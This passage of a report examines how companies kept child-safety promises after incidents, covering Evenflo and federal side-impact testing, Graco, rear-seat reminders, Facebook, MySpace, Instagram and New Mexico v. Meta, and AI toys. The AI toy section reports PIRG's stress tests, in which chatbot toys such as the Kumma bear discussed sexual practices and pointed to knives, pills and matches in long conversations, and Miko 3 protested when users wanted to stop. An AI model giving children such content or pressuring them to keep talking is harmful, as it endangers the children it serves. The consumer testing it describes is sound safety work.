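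In June 2020 a federal judicial panel combined the cases and sent them to a court in Massachusetts, where Judge Denise Casper dismissed them in January 2022. An appeals court revived them that November, according to Keller Rohrback, another of the buyers' law firms. The appeals court held that people who say they overpaid because of a misleading claim have suffered a loss they can sue over, according to Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Holds Alleged Overpayment Enough for Article III Standing* (2022). If overpaying did not count as a loss, a company might face suits over its safety claims only from people whose children had been hurt.

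The buyers' lawyers asked the court to approve a settlement in March 2025, and Judge Casper gave final approval on 25 February 2026. Evenflo agreed to pay $3.5 million into a fund and to give each verified buyer up to $50 in credit. OpenClassActions' *Evenflo Settlement Payments*, a page on a website about such claims, reports 75,785 valid claims. If that is right, the fund holds about $46 per claim before lawyers' fees.

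Evenflo also promised to tell consumers that NHTSA recommends forward-facing car seats rather than boosters for children under 40 pounds, according to Top Class Actions (2025). This promise is easier to enforce than the earlier change of label because it is part of a court-approved settlement, but it concerns a child's weight rather than side-impact testing. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether "side impact tested" was deceptive, and other makers still have no ruling on how good a test must be before they can advertise it.

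### Twenty-six years to a federal test

In 2000 Congress told NHTSA to start work on a rule to make child seats safer, including by reducing head injuries in side impacts. NHTSA said in 2004 that too much was uncertain about how the seats performed in such crashes. In 2012 Congress required a final rule within two years. NHTSA published a proposal in January 2014 and, at the manufacturers' request, gave them until October to comment. The final rule, FMVSS 213a, came out on 30 June 2022.

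The industry caused some of this delay, but there was also a technical obstacle. A fair test needs a dummy that measures side-impact injuries in a small child and gives the same results in different laboratories. After publishing the proposal, NHTSA spent several years checking and refining the Q3s, a dummy representing a three-year-old. In July 2020, under pressure from the subcommittee, it promised to issue the rule adopting the dummy by the end of the year, and it did so that autumn. Congress could easily check whether NHTSA had kept this promise because it named a specific document and a deadline.

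Unlike Evenflo's and Graco's tests, the new test simulates a car door moving in towards the seat, as it would in a collision between two cars, and fails the seat if the forces on the Q3s dummy's head or chest exceed set limits. For babies, laboratories use a dummy representing a one-year-old and check whether its head touches the door. A seat must also hold together, but that is no longer enough to pass.

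NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent about four deaths and 41 injuries a year. It put the cost at $7.37 million a year, or an average of 58 cents per seat, mostly for padding and larger side wings. The estimated benefits are more than twenty times the cost, but they are fairly small in absolute terms because harnessed seats already protect children well. NHTSA estimates that these seats prevented 42% of deaths in side crashes among children under four before seats had to pass a side-impact test.

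### The delay to December 2026

NHTSA gave makers three years to prepare, until 30 June 2025. In November 2024 eight firms asked for an extension, complaining that they could not get enough time in test laboratories and that results varied between laboratories. Two of the eight, Baby Trend and KidsEmbrace, had still been recommending boosters for 30-pound children when the subcommittee reported.

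On 30 May 2025, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date from 30 June 2025 to 5 December 2026 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems*, 2025). The public had until 30 June to comment, so NHTSA could not finish changing the date before the old deadline. It therefore said it would not enforce the side-impact standard until it published a final rule on the proposal. In the meantime, it warned, makers should not describe a seat as meeting the standard unless they had certified that it did. In November 2025, the CPS Board (2025), which advises on training in child passenger safety, still listed the compliance date as "to be determined".

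The requirements now apply to seats made after 5 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026), published two days after that date. An updated frontal test took effect at the same time. Parents can keep using older seats that have not expired and are not under recall. Under NHTSA's 2025 notice, however, the pause in enforcement ends only when the agency publishes its final rule, so whether it is ready to penalize a maker depends on that publication as well as on the compliance date.

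NHTSA's main argument for the delay was that some makers would otherwise have to stop producing seats, which could leave parents with fewer to choose from. This has some weight, since an ordinary child seat is far better than none. But the agency also said many large makers already met the standard, according to Good Morning America's *New car seat regulations go into effect next year* (2025), so a serious shortage seems unlikely.

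The harm from waiting was probably small too. By NHTSA's estimates, seventeen months without the rule's benefits would mean about five more deaths. That figure assumes no maker complied early and every family would have had a new seat at once, so the true number is probably much lower. NHTSA estimated that the delay would also benefit consumers, saving them $10.58 million.

### What the federal test leaves out

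The rule covers seats for children who weigh up to 40 pounds or are up to 110 cm tall, so a booster sold only for children above those limits does not have to pass the side-impact test. According to the subcommittee's staff, NHTSA assumed in its 2014 proposal that companies would raise the minimum weight for their boosters rather than pay for expensive tests. That keeps smaller children in harnessed seats, which is good for them, but it also means that the boosters at the centre of the scandal still have no federal side-impact test.

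NHTSA gives two reasons for the limit. The first is that no side-impact dummy of proven reliability exists for heavier children, and testing a large child's seat with a small dummy could produce a meaningless pass and a false sense of security. The subcommittee made much the same complaint about Evenflo. The second is that a booster lifts a child high enough to benefit from the side curtain airbags in modern cars. This helps families with old cars less, because the standard that led makers to fit these airbags in all rows did not apply to every new vehicle until September 2017.

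The test also simulates only one kind of crash, another car hitting the child's side of the vehicle. These near-side impacts cause 81% of moderate to critical injuries among restrained children under four in side crashes. But they cause only about 60% of the deaths of children in child seats, so many fatal side crashes are of a kind the test does not reproduce. NHTSA left out far-side impacts because what the child hits varies too much from crash to crash. The test does not cover the most violent collisions either. It reproduces a change in speed of about 19 miles per hour, which is at least as severe as 92% of near-side crashes involving restrained children.

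Car beds, in which a baby lies flat, and harnesses without a rigid seat are exempt from the test. In 2025 NHTSA proposed to also exempt all seats made only for school buses. Two manufacturers had said they would otherwise have to stop making theirs, which many preschoolers and children with disabilities depend on.

The agency told Good Morning America in 2025 that it planned no further updates for boosters. The retailer Babylist says companies can still use "side impact tested" to describe their own tests, and it advises parents to ask specifically whether a seat meets FMVSS 213a. That question doesn't help with a booster that starts at 40 pounds, because the standard doesn't apply to it. A parent would have to ask what the company's test measured and what would have counted as a failure.

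### Graco's settlement over its buckles

Graco had made a firmer safety commitment five years before the booster investigation. In 2014 it recalled about six million child seats because their buckles could be hard to open, a danger if a parent has to get a child out of a car quickly. NHTSA investigated whether the company had reported the defect too late. In March 2015 Graco signed a consent order, a binding settlement with a public authority, which set a $10 million penalty. Graco had to pay $3 million to the government and could avoid paying the other $7 million by spending at least that much on child safety over five years. The spending could go towards detecting defects earlier and persuading more parents to register their seats, so that makers can reach them after a recall.

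This was far more enforceable than a press release, because both sides had agreed in advance on a penalty for breaking the promise. Delivery was also easy to define, since Graco either spent the money or did not. But a company can meet such an obligation in full by spending $7 million on a registration campaign that few parents notice. A target for the share of seats registered would have measured success better, though Graco might have refused to accept a penalty for something that depends partly on parents.

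The order lasted five years and covered defects and recalls, not advertising, so it did not apply to Graco's weak side-impact test. The subcommittee's staff found that the company was still using that test in April 2019, while the order was in force. Even an enforceable promise can be too narrow to cover a company's next safety problem.

### The carmakers' rear-seat reminders

In September 2019, twenty carmakers that together sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised to put audible and visible reminders to check the back seat in nearly all their new passenger vehicles by model year 2025. They were responding to the deaths of children left in hot cars, and Congress was considering a bill to require such reminders.

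The promise had a date and a minimum specification, and anyone can verify delivery by checking which models have the alert as standard. This made it much better than "side impact tested", which gave parents nothing to check. But the carmakers promised only an alert, which doesn't have to detect whether a child is in the car. Many of the systems register that someone opened a rear door before the journey and remind the driver at the end of it. That may well help a tired parent who has forgotten a sleeping baby, but it does nothing for a child who climbs into a parked car alone. A driver who gets the same reminder after every shopping trip may also learn to ignore it. A carmaker could therefore keep its promise in full and still prevent fewer deaths than the public expected.

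No regulator could penalise a carmaker for missing the 2025 date or for dropping the feature later. Congress tried to fix this in the infrastructure law of November 2021, which gave NHTSA two years to write a rule requiring rear-seat alerts in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA missed that deadline, as it had missed the one for side impacts. Until the rule is in force, whether the reminders last depends on carmakers' goodwill and buyers' expectations.

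## Social networks: child-safety promises from MySpace to Instagram

A parent can't see how a social network handles complaints or which strangers it lets write to a child, the way a shopper can see whether a car has a rear-seat reminder. Finding out usually requires posing as a child or a worried parent, as state investigators, academics and a former Facebook engineer have all done since 2007. As a result, outsiders know more about how well social networks kept their promises than about how well Mattel kept its promises about paint.

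### Facebook promises to answer complaints

In 2007 investigators working for New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, posed as worried parents of under-age users and complained to Facebook. Facebook answered slowly or not at all, according to The Register (2007). That October it settled with Cuomo, promising to accept emailed complaints about nudity, pornography, harassment and unwelcome contact, and to respond within 24 hours.

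Accounts of the settlement differ on what Facebook had to do within 72 hours of a complaint. The Register reported that it had to act on the complaint, while the NZ Herald reported that it had to tell the person who complained what steps it had taken. Under the NZ Herald's version, Facebook could keep its promise by replying that it had looked at the complaint and taken no action.

Facebook's settlement with New York required an outside examiner, approved by Attorney General Cuomo, to report to his office every six months for two years. Facebook also had to give users and parents a prominent link for telling the examiner how the company had handled their complaints, according to the law firm Proskauer's *New York Attorney General Settlement with Facebook Creates New Model* (2007), so the examiner did not have to rely on Facebook's own records. In this respect the settlement was better than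 X's 2026 commitments to Ofcom, for which X supplies all the figures.

But the examiner could only check how Facebook handled complaints and recommend further measures for handling them. Facebook could have answered every complaint on time while just as many adults approached children as before, since many children who get messages from these adults probably never report them. The examiner's reports went to the attorney general rather than to the public, so parents could not use them to decide whether the site was safe.

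The settlement carried no financial penalty, the NZ Herald noted, but it was more enforceable than a press release because Cuomo could have gone back to Facebook with evidence that it had broken a written agreement. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's attorney general, immediately said the terms were too weak. In *New York Attorney General Cuomo Agreement* (2007), Facebook added its own promise to "continue to develop sophisticated safety technology", which no examiner could have tested.

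The New York arrangement ended in 2009 under its own terms, so it provides no evidence of whether Facebook still answered complaints promptly after that.

### MySpace and the other states

On 14 January 2008, MySpace, then still the larger network in the United States, agreed on a joint statement of principles with the attorneys general of nearly every state. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008) reprints the statement.

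Some of MySpace's promises were concrete. It would let parents submit a child's email address and bar anyone using that address from signing in or creating a profile. It would also create a closed section for high school users under 18 and make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default. Other promises were much looser. In the list published by the State of Maine, MySpace agreed to "dedicate meaningful resources" to education, and to review its icon for reporting abuse and decide whether to change or replace it, which it could do without changing the icon at all.

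Even the concrete promises had obvious gaps. A child whose parents had registered one email address could open another in a few minutes. The attorneys general knew that much depended on verifying users' ages, so MySpace also agreed to organise a task force to review identity-checking tools, according to the Georgia Attorney General (2008). The task force delivered its final report within the year, on 31 December 2008. Six weeks later, the attorneys general were still pushing for age verification, according to *Pact for solid social Web safety measures in Europe* (Collier, 2009).

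Facebook made a similar joint statement with the states later in 2008. The copy on the Arizona Attorney General's website (2018) provides for another two-year examiner, paid for by Facebook, and repeats the deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. The promise now covered far more of the country, but Facebook had to use only its "best efforts" to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours. To prove a breach, an attorney general would have had to show that Facebook could have answered faster, which is much harder than showing that it answered late.

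### Europe sends in testers

In February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace and YouTube, made a voluntary agreement with the European Commission to put safeguards for young users in place by April. According to Collier, these included prominent buttons for reporting abuse and profiles for under-18s that were private by default and could not be found by searching. The agreement, called the Safer Social Networking Principles, eventually had 20 signatories, each of which wrote a declaration explaining how it applied the principles.

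The Commission then paid for independent tests. A team of 13 national experts and two lead experts tested 25 services in their original languages and examined 19 of the declarations, according to a summary of the report for the European Commission. The testers opened accounts as minors to see the default settings a child would get. They also wrote to the sites as a child asking for help would.

The results, announced in February 2010, were poor. About 40% of the companies made under-18s' profiles visible only to friends by default. About a third replied to requests for help, so a child who pressed a prominent new "report abuse" button would most likely have received no reply. Adding the button was easy, but staff still had to read and answer the reports.

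Lobe and Staksrud (2010) published the test results site by site in *Evaluation of the implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles*, so a parent could look up a particular network. Neither the New York settlement nor the joint statements had offered anything like this.

*Results of the Assessment of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking* (Donoso, 2011) reported on a second round, which covered 14 sites. Only two, Bebo and MySpace, showed minors' profiles only to approved contacts by default. This 14% is not directly comparable with the first round's 40%, because the two rounds covered different sets of sites. But two years after the companies signed, most of the sites in the second round still lacked one of the main safeguards.

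In 2008, MySpace promised to make older teenagers' profiles private by default, and three years later independent testers found this setting in place for minors. Most of its competitors did not have it, although they had signed the same principles. Nobody could penalise them, since the Commission could do little more than publish the results and urge them to improve. Publicity may have less effect when most of an industry fails together, because no single company stands out.

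### Britain's family filters

British internet providers made their promise under pressure from the government. In July 2013 the four largest, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, committed to offer every new customer a filter by the end of December, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014). The filters block pornography and other material unsuitable for children on every device that uses the home connection. This is a borderline post-incident promise, because it followed a political campaign more than any single harm. But it had a deadline, and the government asked the regulator Ofcom for three reports on internet safety measures.

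Three of the four providers met the deadline. TalkTalk had offered its filter since May 2011, so it had little to do. Virgin Media launched its filter in February 2014, two months late, and Ofcom found that Virgin Media was still not asking about 65% of new customers whether they wanted it, according to Netimperative.

Few of the customers who saw the filter offer accepted it. ISPreview reported that about 8% of Sky's new customers took the filter in the early months, compared with 36% at TalkTalk. ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) describes how the providers ticked the "yes" box in advance, but customers had to reach the page with the box and could untick it.

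Sky then changed its approach. It began switching the filter on for customers who ignored the question, while still letting anyone turn it off. Ofcom's figures from December 2015, as reported in News Sniffer's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*, show how far Sky had moved ahead of the others:

| Provider | Filter launched | Customers using it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | Late 2013 | 30–40% |
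| TalkTalk | May 2011 | 14% |
| Virgin Media | February 2014 | 12% |
| BT | Late 2013 | 6% |

The default is the most likely reason for Sky's lead, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Sky's 8% in 2014 refers to new customers who were asked, while the 2015 figure covers its customers in general. TalkTalk's apparent fall from 36% to 14% probably reflects the same change in who was counted, since new customers were more likely than existing ones to use a filter. In July 2015, a newspaper had put Sky's figure at about 70%. ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015) doubted this, and Ofcom's lower range suggests the doubts were justified. Even so, Sky's share was at least twice that of its closest rival, whose filter had been available for more than two years longer.

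Low take-up does not mean that the other three broke their promise, which was to offer a choice. Many households also have no children, so surveys of parents are more informative than overall take-up. ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017) reports that 39% of parents of three- and four-year-olds used a network filter, as did 37% of parents of children aged 5 to 15. The filters were therefore still available four years after the promise.

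It is less clear whether the filters worked. Ofcom's 2014 report measured how many people used them, but not how well they blocked what they were supposed to. In the 2015 figures, 97% of those who had adopted a filter called it useful, but a parent rarely learns what a filter missed. Parents would have learned much more from a cheap test of the filters on a list of harmful and harmless sites than from the satisfaction figure.

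### Instagram pauses one product and changes another

In September 2021 Instagram said it was pausing work on a version for children under 13. The Wall Street Journal had just reported on internal research suggesting that the app made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The pause was easy to verify because people would almost certainly have noticed a launch. But Instagram gave no date or condition for ending it, so it could have resumed work the next month without breaking its promise. The pause also did nothing for the teenagers the research was about, who were already using the regular app.

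Instagram made a larger promise in September 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts. By then New Mexico and dozens of other states had sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to children. Instagram would place users under 18 in accounts that, by default, were private, limited who could message them, filtered sensitive content and silenced notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Users under 16 would need a parent's permission to relax these settings. Meta extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025.

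Teen Accounts addressed the main criticism of Instagram's earlier safety tools, which was that many helped only those who found them and switched them on. Meta was now also making a broader promise to parents, that their children had these protections by default, so any failure would affect families who had stopped worrying about it.

### Testing 47 tools one by one

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Béjar led the Facebook team responsible for protecting users. He advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021 and later became a whistleblower. In March 2025 he opened test Teen Accounts and went through Instagram's safety tools. In June and July, Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the tests, according to Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group. Fairplay and other campaigners published the results in September as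 *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

The study compares what Meta promised about Instagram safety features, announced over more than a decade, with what testers found. Only eight of the 47 features were completely effective, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) gives the same share, 17%, and reports that 30 of the 47, or 64%, were ineffective. The other nine fell in between.

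A central promise of Teen Accounts was that Instagram would block adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them. Adults could still do so easily, according to *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* in the Irish Examiner. Béjar told the newspaper that most of the tools were "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed".

Only the first of those four faults is about whether a tool works, while the others are about whether it lasts. A feature that worked when Instagram announced it in 2018 but later disappeared needs a different remedy from one that never worked. The 64% figure combines both kinds of failure. That makes sense from the point of view of a parent, who gets no protection in either case, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how well Meta builds new tools.

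The percentages also count every tool equally, though a block on messages from adult strangers matters far more than a reminder to take a break. The 64% failure rate covers features from many years, not just Teen Accounts. The individual results are more useful than the total, especially those in which an adult account did something Instagram had said adults could not do.

Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts and called the results erroneous and misleading, according to an Associated Press article in The Independent. It also said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. This could be true even if the report is right. A filter that stopped half of all messages from adult strangers would reduce unwanted contact, but a parent who was told that such messages are blocked would still have been misled.

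The study deserves some caution because Béjar had publicly criticised Meta for years, and the groups that published the report used it to call for new laws in the United States and Britain. The university researchers' check makes simple error or exaggeration less likely, though they worked with Béjar rather than repeating the tests without him. A retest of the same list of tools by someone with no stake in the result would settle most of the dispute. No one appears to have published a full one. Three weeks after the study, in its next large announcement, Meta said it would align what Teen Accounts show with the standards for PG-13 films. That may help with disturbing content, but it does not address who can send a child a message.

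### What the New Mexico jury decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had made false public statements about safety while knowing that its products helped adults exploit children (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). CBS News reported that state agents had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded. Cuomo's investigators had done much the same with complaints in 2007, but Torrez took his evidence to a jury.

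On 24 March 2026, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

The jury counted violations in an unusual way. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. The 75,000 violations are therefore an estimate of how many young people were misled. The figure does not show how many of Meta's safety statements were false, or which ones.

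The verdict still matters for post-incident promises. Meta had no general duty to promise New Mexico's teenagers anything about safety, but once it described its platforms as safe, it could be punished for what it said and what it left out. The penalty grew with the number of young people affected. A company that makes a vague or exaggerated safety claim to millions of users could face a very large penalty under a law like this one.

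The court also heard evidence from inside Meta. In a June 2019 test, the company found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who seek to exploit children. In an October 2020 internal chat, an employee said that the feature suggesting people a user may know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. These figures became public because the state sued, and even a well-designed retest by outsiders could not have produced them.

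### From Teen Accounts to a court order

The jury had no power to order Meta to change its practices. Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered in May, without a jury, which changes to require. On 6 August he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in New Mexico, meaning that they harmed public health and safety. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million over five years, most of it for treating young people. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million, about what Meta earned from advertising every day and a half in the second quarter of 2026.

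Several parts of the order turn promises Meta had already made into legal duties, so it would be hard for Meta to argue that they are impossible to meet. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), Meta must keep Teen Accounts in New Mexico for the full five years of the order, with private profiles by default. It may not recommend a minor's account to unconnected adults or let those adults message the minor. It must also stop most notifications to minors between 10 pm and 7 am, the hours it had already chosen for Teen Accounts.

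Other parts go further, requiring Meta to hide "like" counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them, limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, and stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. These duties are specific enough for an outsider to test. For example, anyone with a test account in New Mexico can check whether a notification arrives at midnight.

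Biedscheid refused the state's request for changes to the algorithms that choose what users see, calling its proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also ordered no changes to endless scrolling or automatic video play, although he accepted that they encourage unhealthy use. He reasoned that legislatures should set the rules for features the whole industry uses, and that an order affecting how Meta presents content might conflict with free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

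He also refused to appoint an outside child safety monitor. The state wanted the monitor to choose what to measure, set acceptable levels and require changes, which he thought came close to running the company. Instead, Meta must report in writing to the court and the state by 30 June and 31 December each year.

Facebook's 2007 settlement had an outside examiner but no financial penalty. A court can enforce the 2026 order, but Meta writes the reports. One of the state's experts had warned in testimony that Meta's regular enforcement reports measure how well the company detects harmful content rather than how much harm occurs. A monitor who could measure but not redesign anything might have met the judge's objection and still given the state independent figures. Without one, the state will probably have to run its own tests again.

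Meta's duties may also not take effect for some time. Meta said it would appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*. The five years stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The duties also apply only in New Mexico, where about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024, though Meta could choose to give teenagers elsewhere the same protections.

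A Los Angeles jury also found against Meta in 2026, in a lawsuit over addiction among young users. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The case was mainly about the product's harm, so it is weaker evidence than New Mexico's on whether Meta's safety statements were true. More rulings are likely, since 29 states are suing Meta in federal court and eight others have sued in their own courts, as WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reported in August.

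The sums may also change on appeal. In October, New Mexico won a $25 billion penalty in a separate case over user data. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that experts expect a court to reduce it.

### Optional tools and protective defaults

Sky's filter is the clearest evidence that a default protects more households than an optional tool. Around one in eight British parents without family controls did not know that they existed or how to install them, according to the UK government's *Parents unaware of internet filters, says report*. A default reaches these families, as well as those who meant to switch the filter on but never did. A company that offers only an optional tool can truthfully say it kept its promise while most children remain without the protection.

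Turning a protection on by default gives it to more people but doesn't make it work. Instagram's block on messages to children from adults they don't know was on by default, and adults still got through. A faulty default is arguably worse than a faulty optional tool, because parents who have heard that their child is protected automatically have less reason to check what the protection does than parents who turn a tool on themselves. Companies that advertise a default should therefore expect outsiders to hold it to a higher standard.

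Default settings for teenagers also depend on knowing which users are teenagers. A 14-year-old who gives a false date of birth gets an adult's account without the protections. In 2008 MySpace promised better software for spotting such users, but the problem is still unsolved, and it also affects ChatGPT's protections for teenagers.

The New Mexico order only partly deals with it. Biedscheid concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children, even to check their age. Instead, Meta must ask for proof of age when its systems predict that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't provide it within 30 days. If Meta can't estimate a user's age precisely, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise. This will put some adults in teenagers' accounts, which is annoying but easy to correct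 because they can report the mistake, while children in adults' accounts have every reason not to.

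## AI toys: the Kumma bear and the retests that followed

A company that sells talking teddy bears can't plausibly say, as a social network can, that it doesn't know which of its users are children. But it usually relies on another company's language model, built for adults, to answer them. FoloToy's bear Kumma failed a consumer group's tests in November 2025, and both FoloToy and its supplier, OpenAI, reacted within days. The same group has since tested the bear twice more, which rarely happens after a company says it has fixed a product.

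### Who controls what a toy says

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, could say only lines that writers had composed in advance. The doll sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, where software chose the most suitable line. A chatbot toy also records the child and sends the words over the internet, but its replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from huge amounts of text. The model composes a new reply each time, so nobody has read it before the child hears it. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) explain in PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that generating replies this way makes the toys more lifelike and less predictable.

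A safety promise from any one company may cover only part of an AI toy, because the toymaker, the model's supplier and sometimes the owner share control of it. The toymaker decides when the microphone records. Kumma listens only while the child holds down a button in its paw, whereas Grok, a toy rocket from the company Curio, listens whenever it is on. The toymaker also chooses the model, tells it how to talk to children and may add filters that block certain subjects. The supplier trains the model, builds in its own safeguards and sets the terms on which toymakers may use it. Kumma's owners also had some control, because FoloToy's website let them replace the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with others.

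### What PIRG found in 2025

PIRG bought four toys: Kumma, Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), the small wheeled robot Miko 3, and Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough for a full test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions early in a conversation and others during sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the child's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

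Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence. Kumma was much worse in long conversations. Running on GPT-4o, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers had not mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches. Running on a model from Mistral, another AI company, it explained how to light a match.

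Grok kept to its limits even in long sessions. Miko 3 remembered what the user had told it for a few exchanges at most, which made it a dull companion but also hard to lead step by step towards a forbidden subject. But both toys said where to find plastic bags, and Miko 3 also suggested where to look for matches.

OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations. A toymaker that tests its product with single questions could easily miss this, and a child may well talk to a favourite toy for an hour.

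The testers were adults who raised the sexual topics themselves and, in one conversation, kept pressing. PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The toys' answers to the same question also varied, so the tests show that Kumma's safeguards could fail badly but not how often they would fail with a child. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tested AI toys itself and judged 27% of their answers inappropriate, but that share also depends on what the testers chose to ask.

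The researchers also found a fault in Miko's parental controls that did not depend on asking the robot provocative questions. Miko advertised screen-time limits as part of a paid subscription. The researchers bought one and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, but the robot kept running because the limit applied only to a section of the phone app. Parents who paid for this protection would probably have assumed it covered the toy.

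### How Kumma came back on sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, but did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. During the pause, Kumma's page stayed online but listed the bear as sold out, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*.

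Reports of the bear's return give different days but are compatible. Landymore describes a statement FoloToy posted on a Monday, announcing that it had begun "gradually restoring product sales" after a full week of review. Given when the pause began, this was almost certainly 24 November. AFP reported that the bear was available on a Thursday, presumably the 27th, in an article the broadcaster eNCA ran as *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. Thursday was the day AFP checked the website, after sales had already resumed.

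The reports are harder to reconcile on which model the toys used. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. When AFP checked on Thursday, the website named Coze, ByteDance's platform. FoloToy may have been slow to update an old page, but neither company answered Landymore's questions. The website's wording is also weak evidence of which model a toy is running.

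FoloToy disclosed very little about the audit. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards and had "deployed enhanced safety rules" through its cloud system, but it did not say what faults it had found, how it had tested the changes or how the toys had performed. It called the audit internal, and no outsider appears to have seen the results. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, told Landymore that a week seemed short but that "the real question is if the products perform better than before." Performance is the right test, because a week may be enough to repair a filter, and even a longer audit would not help children if the bear still failed afterwards.

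### The retests of 2025 and 2026

PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. The group's next annual report, *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, covered seven chatbot toys. PIRG had already tested at least four of them in 2025, three for its November report and the Alilo bunny later that year.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
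| Kumma | Sexual and dangerous answers, especially in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers | Sexually explicit answers again, and directions to knives and bleach |
| Miko 3 | Sometimes protested when the user wanted to stop | Protested less often, and parents could turn the chatbot off |
| Curio's Grok | Listened whenever it was on | Still listened whenever it was on |

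The worst results came from the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda gave sexually explicit answers and a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the same weakness that PIRG had found in Kumma a year earlier. Ropet's robotic pet took photographs of a researcher while in "Minor Mode", which the company says prevents this.

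Alilo, which markets its bunny for children as young as three, also made a promise, telling NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process". The wording was similar to FoloToy's "full week of rigorous review", and parents could not have told from the two statements which toy would improve. When PIRG retested the toys a year later, it found that Kumma had improved but that Alilo's fix was "insufficient".

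FoloToy probably carried out some kind of audit, since the bear's behaviour changed, and PIRG has verified that the changes worked against the faults it had found. The changes have lasted a year, longer than many safety measures that companies announce after bad publicity. But it is unclear whether FoloToy's filters or the new model caused the improvement. If the model did, another change of supplier could undo it. A toymaker can also block only the subjects that a published report mentions, so a good retest should include new ones.

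Nobody could have forced FoloToy to keep its promise. If it had lied about its safeguards, American authorities might have treated that as a deceptive practice, but a case would have been hard to pursue because the company is in Singapore and used vague words like "strengthened".

### How far OpenAI's rules reach

OpenAI's suspension enforced an existing rule. Its policies require companies that use its models not to expose minors to sexual or violent content and to "keep minors safe". OpenAI told PIRG that it offers these companies tools for detecting harmful material and monitors its services for violations, but PIRG could not determine whether toymakers must use the tools. OpenAI also told PIRG that it doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, which is hard to reconcile with letting toymakers put them in toys for three-year-olds.

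OpenAI did suspend FoloToy, and quickly. But the suspension did less to protect children from Kumma, because the bear was back on sale in under two weeks. It also did nothing about the Mistral model that had explained how to light a match. The suspension may still have encouraged FoloToy to improve its safeguards, since a toymaker that keeps losing suppliers will eventually have no good ones left.

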